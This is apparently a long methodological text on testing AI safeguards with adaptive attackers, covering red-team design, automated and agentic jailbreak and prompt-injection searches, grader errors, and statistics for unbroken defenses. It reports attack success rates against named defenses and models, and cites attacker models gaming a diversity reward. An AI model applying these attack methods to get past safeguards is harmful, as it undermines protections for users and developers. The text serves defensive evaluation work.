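The company that sells the email assistant has said exactly what would prove it wrong. It now needs attackers capable of doing so, because even a precise claim can pass a weak test when it is false. The company must decide what the attackers may know, who they should be, how to pay them and when they should stop. If they fail, it must work out whether the safeguard was strong or the attacks were weak.

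### What the attackers know and see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate gradients. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, but gets back both answers and numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible word. An output-only attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees.

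A detector's confidence scores help testers see whether their attacks are improving. Suppose the assistant's incoming-mail filter rates one email 97% likely to be an attack and a reworded version 80%, and blocks both. A tester who sees the ratings knows that the rewording helped, which a tester who sees only that both emails were blocked can't tell. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four published detectors, they gave their search program each detector's confidence score.

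Testers see the filter's ratings, although real attackers would not. This extra access partly makes up for the test lasting only two weeks, when a popular product may face thousands of attackers for years. It also makes the result apply to more cases. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defense that resists white-box attackers should also resist those who know less, but that the reverse doesn't follow.

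The case for revealing the design is even stronger, because Kerckhoffs's principle rules out relying on a secret method. Carlini and colleagues allow small, replaceable secrets, but only if attackers cannot work them out by querying the system. A defense that adds the same random numbers to every output fails this condition, because an attacker can find the numbers by subtracting the output he expected from the one he got. In the email assistant, a code word that changes with every message might qualify as an acceptable secret, but the way the filter works would not.

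The contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues did not know that some of the agents they attacked had defenses. They still beat those defenses, but Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system.

An attacker can also learn about a defense from the results of its own attempts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap automated attacker against ten defenses and five models. The attacker was not told which defense it faced and received only the success rate of each attempt. The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The search by Nasr and colleagues, which had access to PIGuard's scores, succeeded in 49% to 71% of scenarios on four other models. That access probably explains part of the gap, though the models and budgets also differed.

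Testers' extra access can go beyond what the claim covers. Carlini and colleagues say an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defender's stated threat model. The email company's claim excludes attackers who have the model's weights. If testers succeed only by using the weights, the company learns how a leak would weaken its defense, but the result doesn't refute its claim.

### People and programs

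Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that all these attackers share. The attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to working, selects the most promising attempts and updates the approach before proposing again. A human contestant follows the same steps as a program. The methods differ mainly in how they generate new inputs and how finely they score them.

Gradient methods use the model's internals to propose attacks. Because these methods are unreliable on text, Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that use ordinary words instead.

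In automated search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts. The search needs a finer score than success or failure, because most early attempts fail and would all get the same score. Nasr and colleagues had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Ma and colleagues instead tried each text on several user requests and counted how many times it worked.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, and its progress can be sudden. Against Data Sentinel, the defense that checks for a secret word, the attacking model's first attempts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable one. A tester who stopped early would have reported that the defense worked.

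People are more expensive and less consistent than programs, but they still find attacks that programs miss. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the crowd beat the search by 100% to 69%, but the gap was smaller for individuals. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once on each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have succeeded in more scenarios. The crowd's perfect record may owe as much to its size and variety as to human ingenuity.

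There is reason to hire several different attackers instead of one for longer. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) compared three language models as attackers on a benchmark of 21 simulated tasks. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. They also made three times as many attempts, so some of the gain came from the extra attempts.

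Large contests provide a much wider variety of attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest run by Gray Swan in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A collection of attacks that beat last year's weaker models is therefore a poor test of a strong new one.

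### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they broke. But an AI agent can use a different strategy for each defense, since it can read about the defense, write an attack for it, run the attack and try again.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could break defenses. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified defenses used as exercises in a Google self-study course. The agent received each defense's description and code, and had to produce altered images that fooled the defense. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses.

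Scores on the exercises were a poor guide to how well a model could break real defenses. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on the exercises, solving 79% and 75%. But Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, which had messy research code, and Sonnet broke 13%. A company that uses an automated attacker should therefore ask which real systems it has broken. These agents date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

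Newer agents have improved the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and full access to the models under attack, and asked them to write better algorithms. Against an OpenAI filter model, the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the best new one on 80%. On MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injected instructions, success rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed that algorithm on other models. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did far worse without the library of earlier work.

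*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports a similar improvement against AI agents that use tools. With one attack on each test case, an AI researcher's methods succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best search method. The AI researcher ran on stronger models than the search methods did, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the methods.

*Claudini* recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defense. That seems reasonable, since a team with little experience of attacking defenses can now get a competent adaptive attack from a program, which removes the common excuse of inexperience. But the test is not sufficient, because Jain and colleagues warn that a model used as an attacker may refuse to write some attacks that people can still pursue, having been trained by its developer to refuse. A test report should therefore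 state how often the automated attacker refused, or those refusals will be mistaken for successes of the defense.

### Independence and pay

Builders should attack their own defense first. Nasr and colleagues think builders are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand. They also ask builders to release code and a simple way for others to try the defense. After that, the evidence should come from people with no reason to want the attack to fail.

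Clymer and colleagues describe how an imaginary developer might choose and pay its attackers. It hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and pays them a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. It also runs a public bounty program that pays only for successes. The contractors own no shares in the company, because a shareholder loses money if a successful attack delays the product. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, so that nobody collects a wage while repeating the same few ideas.

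Each kind of pay can distort a test. A flat wage gives testers no reason to keep working hard after the easy ideas have failed. Testers paid only for success may leave for an easier target, and then the strongest safeguard gets the least effort. Bonuses also steer testers toward whatever the scoring rule rewards, as in the contest that rewarded the shortest attack. Combining a wage with a bonus reduces these problems, but someone still has to check what the testers spent their time on.

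The testers should also report to someone other than the team that built the safeguard. A manager whose launch depends on the result can weaken a test without lying, for instance by ruling a successful attack out of scope. The company can prevent this by sending the full results directly to whoever decides on the release, and by letting an outsider settle disputes about which attacks count.

The test should also limit what the defenders do with the testers' attempts. If they retrain the filter every evening on that day's attacks, it will become good at recognizing those particular testers, and the result will be weak evidence of how well it stops anyone else. But a real product does get repairs, so allowing none during the test can make attackers look too successful. Clymer and colleagues have their developer repair the safeguard every 24 hours, as it would in use, or sooner if a tester has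 already obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day. Otherwise a tester with one good method could get through the whole list of forbidden requests before the first repair, while a real attacker would need time to act on each answer.

Bans require a similar compromise, because constantly banning testers would waste their time and make the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues instead have the developer tell testers when it would have banned them, and add the time a real attacker would have needed to get a new account.

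Testers also need whatever outsiders will have, including the internet, other AI models and any published jailbreaks. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards on launch day, the testers should have that description beforehand. After the test, the developer can train on the testers' attacks, but the new version then needs to be tested with new attacks because the old ones are in its training data.

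### Budget and stopping rule

Before testing starts, the company should write down how much effort the attackers will spend and when they will stop. If it can stop whenever it likes, it will be tempted to stop while no attacks are succeeding. If Anthropic had ended its February 2025 public challenge after five days, the defense would have looked like a complete success, but four people got through all eight questions in the last two days.

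The attackers testing the defense need at least the budget that the claim allows an attacker. The company could add a rule that if anyone finds a new type of attack in the last three days, everyone gets another week. A late discovery suggests that there is more to find, and setting the rule in advance keeps the company from dismissing the discovery as bad luck.

A report should show how the attack success rate grew with effort, as well as the final rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, complain that most papers give a single result, at whatever level of effort the researchers' resources allowed. The search by Nasr and colleagues could make 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so raising the limit by a few hundred would probably have changed little. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers were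 still gaining when they reached the limit of 15 rounds, so their success rates underestimate what a more patient attacker would achieve.

Evaluators need to budget separately for repeating attacks, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test in which evaluators tried to get an agent to carry out five harmful tasks. Repeating the same attacks raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

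### How much adaptation adds

The same 2025 CAISI report gives a clear example of what a tailored attack can do. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then assembled a red team to develop attacks for this model.

The team developed its attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on other tasks it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Using separate tasks mattered because the attacks might have worked only on the examples the team had practiced on. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel, so an attacker might not need to know much about the specific setting where a company uses the agent. The model is now obsolete, but the test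 shows how much results on old and new attacks can differ for the same model and kind of task.

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues distinguishes learning by the attacker from repetition. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model, the defender, does a job such as scoring suppliers or answering support tickets, and some of the text it reads comes from an attacker. The attacker, also a language model, has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's response after each one. The defender starts afresh in every round, as a chatbot does when someone opens a new conversation.

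| Defending model | Attacker succeeded in round 1 | Succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(In their summary on ICML's website, Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) In a test limited to the first round, all three models would have looked almost perfect and about equally good.

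An attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing along the way. To test whether learning helped, Jain and colleagues hid the earlier attempts and responses from the attacker in three scenarios. It then failed in all 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them succeeded in 13 of 36 with the same number of attempts. The sample is small and covers few scenarios, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

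In another experiment, the defender's memory also affected the results. Attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender that forgot each attempt, and in 17 of 54 against one that remembered. A company might prefer to report the lower figure, but that figure would be misleading for any product where an attacker can start a new conversation.

The models also had very different weaknesses, which the averages hide. In a larger follow-up with a single attacker, Opus gave away a password in 38 of 60 contests, while Gemini did so in 12. When the attacker forged an official-looking update in another scenario, Gemini accepted it 47 times out of 60, and Opus never did. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, they worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on a different model only 12% of the time, so attacks borrowed from another model's test would have missed most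 of the weaknesses these attackers found.

### Signs of a weak test

A defense may be breakable even if no attacker broke it in testing. Several checks, most of them easy to run, can show that the attackers never really tested the defense.

**The attack fails even without the defense.** In that case, the test cannot show that the defense did anything, as with the fixed AgentDojo attack on GPT-5 Mini. Sometimes the cause is a small programming mistake. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one invisible space character cut an attack's success rate by 28%. Such mistakes rarely produce an error message, so the failure looks like bad luck. Even among reasonable ways of running the same attack on the same small model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

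**More effort does not raise success.** A success rate that climbs and then levels off may mean that the remaining cases are hard, but one that stays near zero however long the attack runs more often means that the attack is stuck. The tester then needs a different kind of attack, because a longer run of the same one will probably fail too. For example, *APEX* (2026), which introduces a defense of the same name, reports that AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks against an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper leaves this trial out of its adaptive results because AutoDojo put so little extra pressure on the agent, and it acknowledges that a broader test would need other methods. Excluding the trial was more careful than counting the failed attack as a success for the defense, but that combination of model and tasks still lacks a strong test.

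**An attack without limits fails.** A tester who may change every pixel of a photograph by any amount can turn a cat into a dog, so the classifier's accuracy ought to collapse. If it doesn't, the attack or the code that runs it is faulty. A similar check for the email assistant would be to switch off both filters and have the user openly ask it to send the planted code to an outside address. If no code arrives, the system for detecting successful attacks probably doesn't work.

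A black-box attacker has less access to the model than a white-box attacker, so if the black-box attack does better, as happened with thermometer encoding, something is blocking the white-box attack, such as gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's outputs sometimes worked where gradient attacks had failed. The tester should report the stronger result and find out why the other attack did worse.

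**The score improves but the attack doesn't work.** Attack programs optimize a score chosen by the tester, which may be the wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in many evaluations of image defenses, where even a perfect search for the highest score could have missed a successful attack. According to Beyer and colleagues, many attacks on language models have a similar flaw because they aim to make the answer begin with a fixed, agreeable phrase. Some models naturally agree in different words and so appear more robust than they are, while others produce the phrase and then refuse. A defense called R2D2, trained against one attack of this type, resisted others like it but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewords the whole request.

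**The testers miss a weakness that someone planted.** Airport inspectors check screeners by sending dummy weapons through the machines. A developer can check its testers in a similar way by giving them a copy of its safeguard with a deliberate hole, such as one kind of attachment left unfiltered, without telling them. If four out of five teams find the hole, their failure to find one in the real product is some evidence that it has no similar hole. If no team finds it, the test was weak, however many hours it took. The planted hole has to be about as hard to find as a real flaw, which is difficult to judge, and finding it is little evidence that the testers would find other kinds of flaw. The developer must also keep the altered copy away from customers.

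A test can be misleading if the grader misjudges which attempts succeeded. For jailbreaks, the grader is usually another language model. Beyer and colleagues used two popular graders to judge more than five million answers, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. A defense that looks bad under one grader could therefore look respectable just because its builders chose the other.

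A grader that misses harmful answers makes a defense look stronger than it is, while false alarms make it look weaker, especially over many attempts. If a grader mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works still has about a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

A defense can also cause grading errors by changing how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that models with Circuit Breakers, which derail harmful answers partway, set off more false alarms than ordinary models. That could have made the defense look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so false alarms are unlikely to explain their 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers.

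Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for each new attack or defense, which takes a few hours. The sample should include answers that the grader marked as safe, because any missed failures would be among them. Answers need especially careful checking when a program rewards the attacker for a high score. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defense.

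Testers should also describe the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues noted that papers usually present only the final, successful attack, so readers never see how the attackers found it or what else they tried. When a defense survives, the failed attacks are the only evidence for it. Readers who see them may recognize that 10,000 attempts were slight rewordings of one idea, or think of an approach that nobody tried.

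### A checklist

The questions below can help a reader decide how seriously to take a test report. A bad answer about pay or staffing is a reason for caution. If an attack never worked even with the defense removed, or if the grader was unreliable, the result is close to worthless until someone repeats that part of the test.

| Ask | Be doubtful if |
|---|---|
| Did the attackers know how every layer works? | The defense relied on keeping its method secret |
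| What did they see after each attempt? | They saw less than a real attacker could |
| Who or what attacked? | There was only one program, or one run of it |
| What have they broken before? | They have beaten only exercises or obsolete models |
| How did the company pay them? | They earned the same whether or not they succeeded, or owned shares |
| Who received the results? | The team that built the safeguard could filter them |
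| Did the safeguard change during the test? | The developer trained it on the testers' attempts more often than it would in normal use |
| When did the test stop, and why? | Nobody fixed the budget and stopping rule in advance |
| How did success grow with effort? | It was still rising at the end, or never left zero |
| Did each attack work without the defense? | Nobody checked, or it failed there too |
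| Did an attack without limits succeed? | It failed, which points to a fault in the test |
| Did more access help? | Black-box attacks did better than white-box ones |
| Did the testers find a planted weakness? | They missed it, or it was far too easy |
| Did people check the grader? | They read only the answers it marked as harmful |
| Does the report describe the failed attacks? | It gives only a total number of attempts or hours |

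## Calculating what an unbroken defense shows

Even if a test does well on every question in that checklist and nobody breaks the safeguard, the safeguard could still have flaws that the attackers missed. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how common those flaws could be and how much the result should change a reader's mind.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n attacks at random from a large pool, and a share p of the attacks in that pool would work. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a result with no successes would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would need luck of less than one chance in 20, which leaves the values for which

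(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

If n random attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 failed attacks and 0.3% after 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public collections of harmful prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. The clean result is strong evidence against higher rates. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would get through all 520 only 0.5% of the time, while a model that fails on 0.1% would do so 59% of the time.

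### FAR.AI's test of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of the FAR.AI test that Gleave described. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core techniques that carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play. The others add something to a core technique, such as an encoding or a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million variants. A program picked 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

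The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every variant on every request would have been impractical, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

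| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all variants could still be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol. In a pool of 100 million, that would be 300,000, though the true number could be zero. This limit assumes that the program drew evenly from the whole pool, but it drew about 43 variants for each core technique, so it under-sampled any technique that allows more combinations than the rest. The 500 expert variants don't lower the limit, because a person chose them and the rule applies only to random draws.

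The pool contains no adaptive attacks, because running a search against each model for so many variants and requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol therefore come from a test that omitted the attacks most likely to break them.

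The automated graders also missed real jailbreaks. Members of the team read 600 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models and found 246 jailbreaks, of which the graders had missed 58, or 23.6%. If the graders missed that share for every variant, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the bar. In biology they missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. The misses can't be quite so evenly spread, since ten expert variants cleared the bar for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

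The 600 answers included no real jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the graders' miss rate on those models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that missed jailbreaks don't change the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, where the graders found many jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for a model whose result is zero, because a few missed jailbreaks would overturn that result.

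### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI also used two methods to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The simpler method divides the money spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The other estimate imagines an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and tries variants one at a time. He tests each variant on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. He then tests the survivors on 103 requests, and stops at the first variant that clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is roughly

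price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy

- The price per attempt is what the company charges for a typical attack and the model's answer.
- The attempts per variant are the first eight, plus another 95 for each variant that survives them.
- The number of variants tried depends on how rare successful ones are. If one in 50 passes both steps, the attacker expects to try about 50.
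- The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful variants closely resemble each other. Ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks.

Suppose an attempt costs five cents, a tenth of variants survive the first step, one in 50 passes both steps, and the redundancy factor is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average, so the total cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $88. FAR.AI's own estimates for this attacker are below.

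| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

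Readers can easily confuse the two estimates. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while the table puts it at $206. The $24 is the average spent per jailbreak found, while the $206 also includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks. The announcement adds that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the test found no universal jailbreak in biology.

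All twelve unbroken entries in the table have the same floor of about $14,200. With no successes, the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI substitutes the limit from the rule of three. The floor therefore reflects how much testing FAR.AI did and is almost no evidence of how strong each model is. Grok's biology safeguards get the same figure as Fable 5's, and a larger test that also found nothing would have raised the floor without any change to the models. The floor also applies only to someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

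### From a failed attack to a probability

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often attacks from a given pool succeed. Someone deciding whether to rely on a defense also wants to know the probability that it is sound, meaning that the claim made for it is true. Bayes' rule gives that probability from the prior, which is the probability of soundness before any testing, and the test's detection power.

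If 50 of 1,000 new defenses are sound, the prior is 5%. This share is illustrative, since nobody knows the true one. The example uses a detection power of 0.69, the success rate of the automated search that Nasr and colleagues compared with human contestants. A test this powerful would catch about 655 of the 950 flawed defenses and miss 295. Those 295 would survive along with the 50 sound ones, so a surviving defense has a 50 in 345 chance of being sound, or about 15%.

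If π is the prior and d is the detection power, the general formula is

P(sound | survived) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − d))

| Prior | After a test of power 0.69 | After a test of power 0.9 | After two independent tests of power 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 45% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

With a prior of 5%, a defense that survives one very good test is still more likely flawed than sound. Surviving a second test of the same quality raises the probability that it is sound to 84%. By the earlier rule p < B / (B + H), the remaining 16% chance of error is low enough if the harm from a failure is at most about five times the benefit. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the defense would have to survive four such tests, all independent.

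People who disagree about the prior can use the same table. A company that has spent years improving its safeguards might argue for a prior of 50%, but it should explain why, because a high prior can raise the final figure more than the test does.

It is harder to argue about detection power without measuring it. Kaur recommends trying the same attack procedure on a reference model known to have the weakness, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The planted hole described earlier would also work. If four of five teams find the hole, the best estimate of detection power is 0.8, though with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

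The formula also assumes that a sound defense always survives, and Kaur shows how much depends on this. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of the systems that are too risky to release and 10% of those that are acceptable. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures in a row raise them by a factor of 7.6. A team could break that many acceptable systems if it had far more time and money than the claim allows an attacker. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a red team can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

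### Tests that repeat each other

The 84% in the table depends on the two tests being independent. With a 5% prior, the first test misses 95 of the 950 flawed defenses, and an independent second test would catch nine-tenths of those. But suppose half of the 95 have a kind of flaw that neither test can find. About 50 flawed defenses then survive both tests, alongside the 50 sound ones, so the probability that a surviving defense is sound is about 50%. If all 95 have such a flaw, the second test adds nothing and the probability stays at 34%.

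Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that even teams with no contact produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two red teams working separately can likewise overlook the same difficult attack. Hiring testers who use different methods helps more than hiring testers who have no contact with each other.

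Attacks within a single test can repeat each other too. Suppose testers write 1,000 attacks from 40 templates, with 25 attacks per template. If one attack fails, others from the same template will probably fail for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attacks per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if attacks from the same template succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to 40, and the limit is about 7%. Kaur, who uses this correction, warns that it is an approximation.

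The correction matters when testers want to draw conclusions about templates they did not use. FAR.AI's program sampled all 23 core techniques in its pool, so similarities between variants don't undermine the 0.3% limit for that pool. For jailbreaks built on other core techniques, the number of variants hardly matters, and the test is more like 23 trials than 1,000. Even if the 23 were a random sample of all core techniques, which they weren't, up to about one in eight of the others could still work, by the rule of three.

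*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that automated attackers repeat themselves a great deal. The study compared two programs that learn to write prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith hijacked the model in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen.

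The most effective of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different model and a different training method, and the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four cases. The evidence is thin, since the gap outside the first case was only one or two tasks. Zorz also points out that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026).

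He and colleagues suspect that each program found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Both programs get a reward for variety, but it depends on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To check, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and rate how well those strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. The ratings for both programs stopped improving early in the run, while the number of successful attacks kept growing. (The team was also promoting its own program, which rewards new strategies and scored much better on this measure.)

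The study concerns attacks used for training, but the same caution applies to those used for testing. Anyone who reports that a safeguard withstood 7,000 attacks should also state how many strategies those attacks used. FAR.AI's redundancy factor is one attempt to measure this. It checks which techniques each pair of variants shares, so a reworded variant doesn't count as new.

With human attackers, the number of attempts can be even more misleading. Kaur argues that when an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole campaign is one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person. So the 183 people who failed to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first prototype made at most 183 trials, which puts the upper limit on the success rate among similar people at about 1.6%. In the public challenge that followed, 4 of 339 participants,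 or 1.2%, got through all eight questions. The system and the questions had changed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but 1.2% is below the earlier limit.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing works well for moderately low failure rates. Engineers assessing the system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain used a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), supporting such a figure takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. The rule of three gives 30,000 tests.

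Testing takes impractically long for the strictest requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the aircraft target mentioned earlier. Such a program would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so one copy would take more than 1.1 million years to fail, on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

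Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from a different direction. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or strong reasons for confidence before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could provide such strong reasons, because the record of past projects is usually short.

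Aircraft makers partly get around the problem by requiring less evidence at first. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new type initially needs only enough evidence for its first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then serves as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. An AI company can also release a product to a few users first, but it gains less from doing so because attackers may ignore the product until it has many users, and each new version of the model weakens the evidence collected on the old one.

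Cheaper computing has helped. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that engineers could now simulate far more tests and that no single limit applies to every system. But they warned that more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and whatever judges the results. This is a serious concern for AI, because if an automated grader always marks a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, a million extra tests will not reveal the problem.

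All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Kaur shows that without some link between the two, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the system may fail on inputs that are very rare in the test but common in use. An attacker deliberately sends those inputs. The choice of inputs can make a large difference: 6.3% of FAR.AI's random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's variants. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model.

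Fixing the flaws that testers find doesn't remove this advantage, because ordinary testing tends to find the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users could safely ignore such a fault, but an attacker who discovered how to trigger it could do so every day.

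## Using proofs and system design in place of attack results

A proof covers every input of a stated kind, so it can rule out rare faults that testing would take centuries to find. A developer who has proved a property does not need to cite failed attacks as evidence for it. But a proof establishes only the property stated, and for AI safeguards that is usually much less than the developer wants to claim.

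### Certified robustness for classifiers

A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if there is a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit alters the classifier's label. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much robustness it guarantees.

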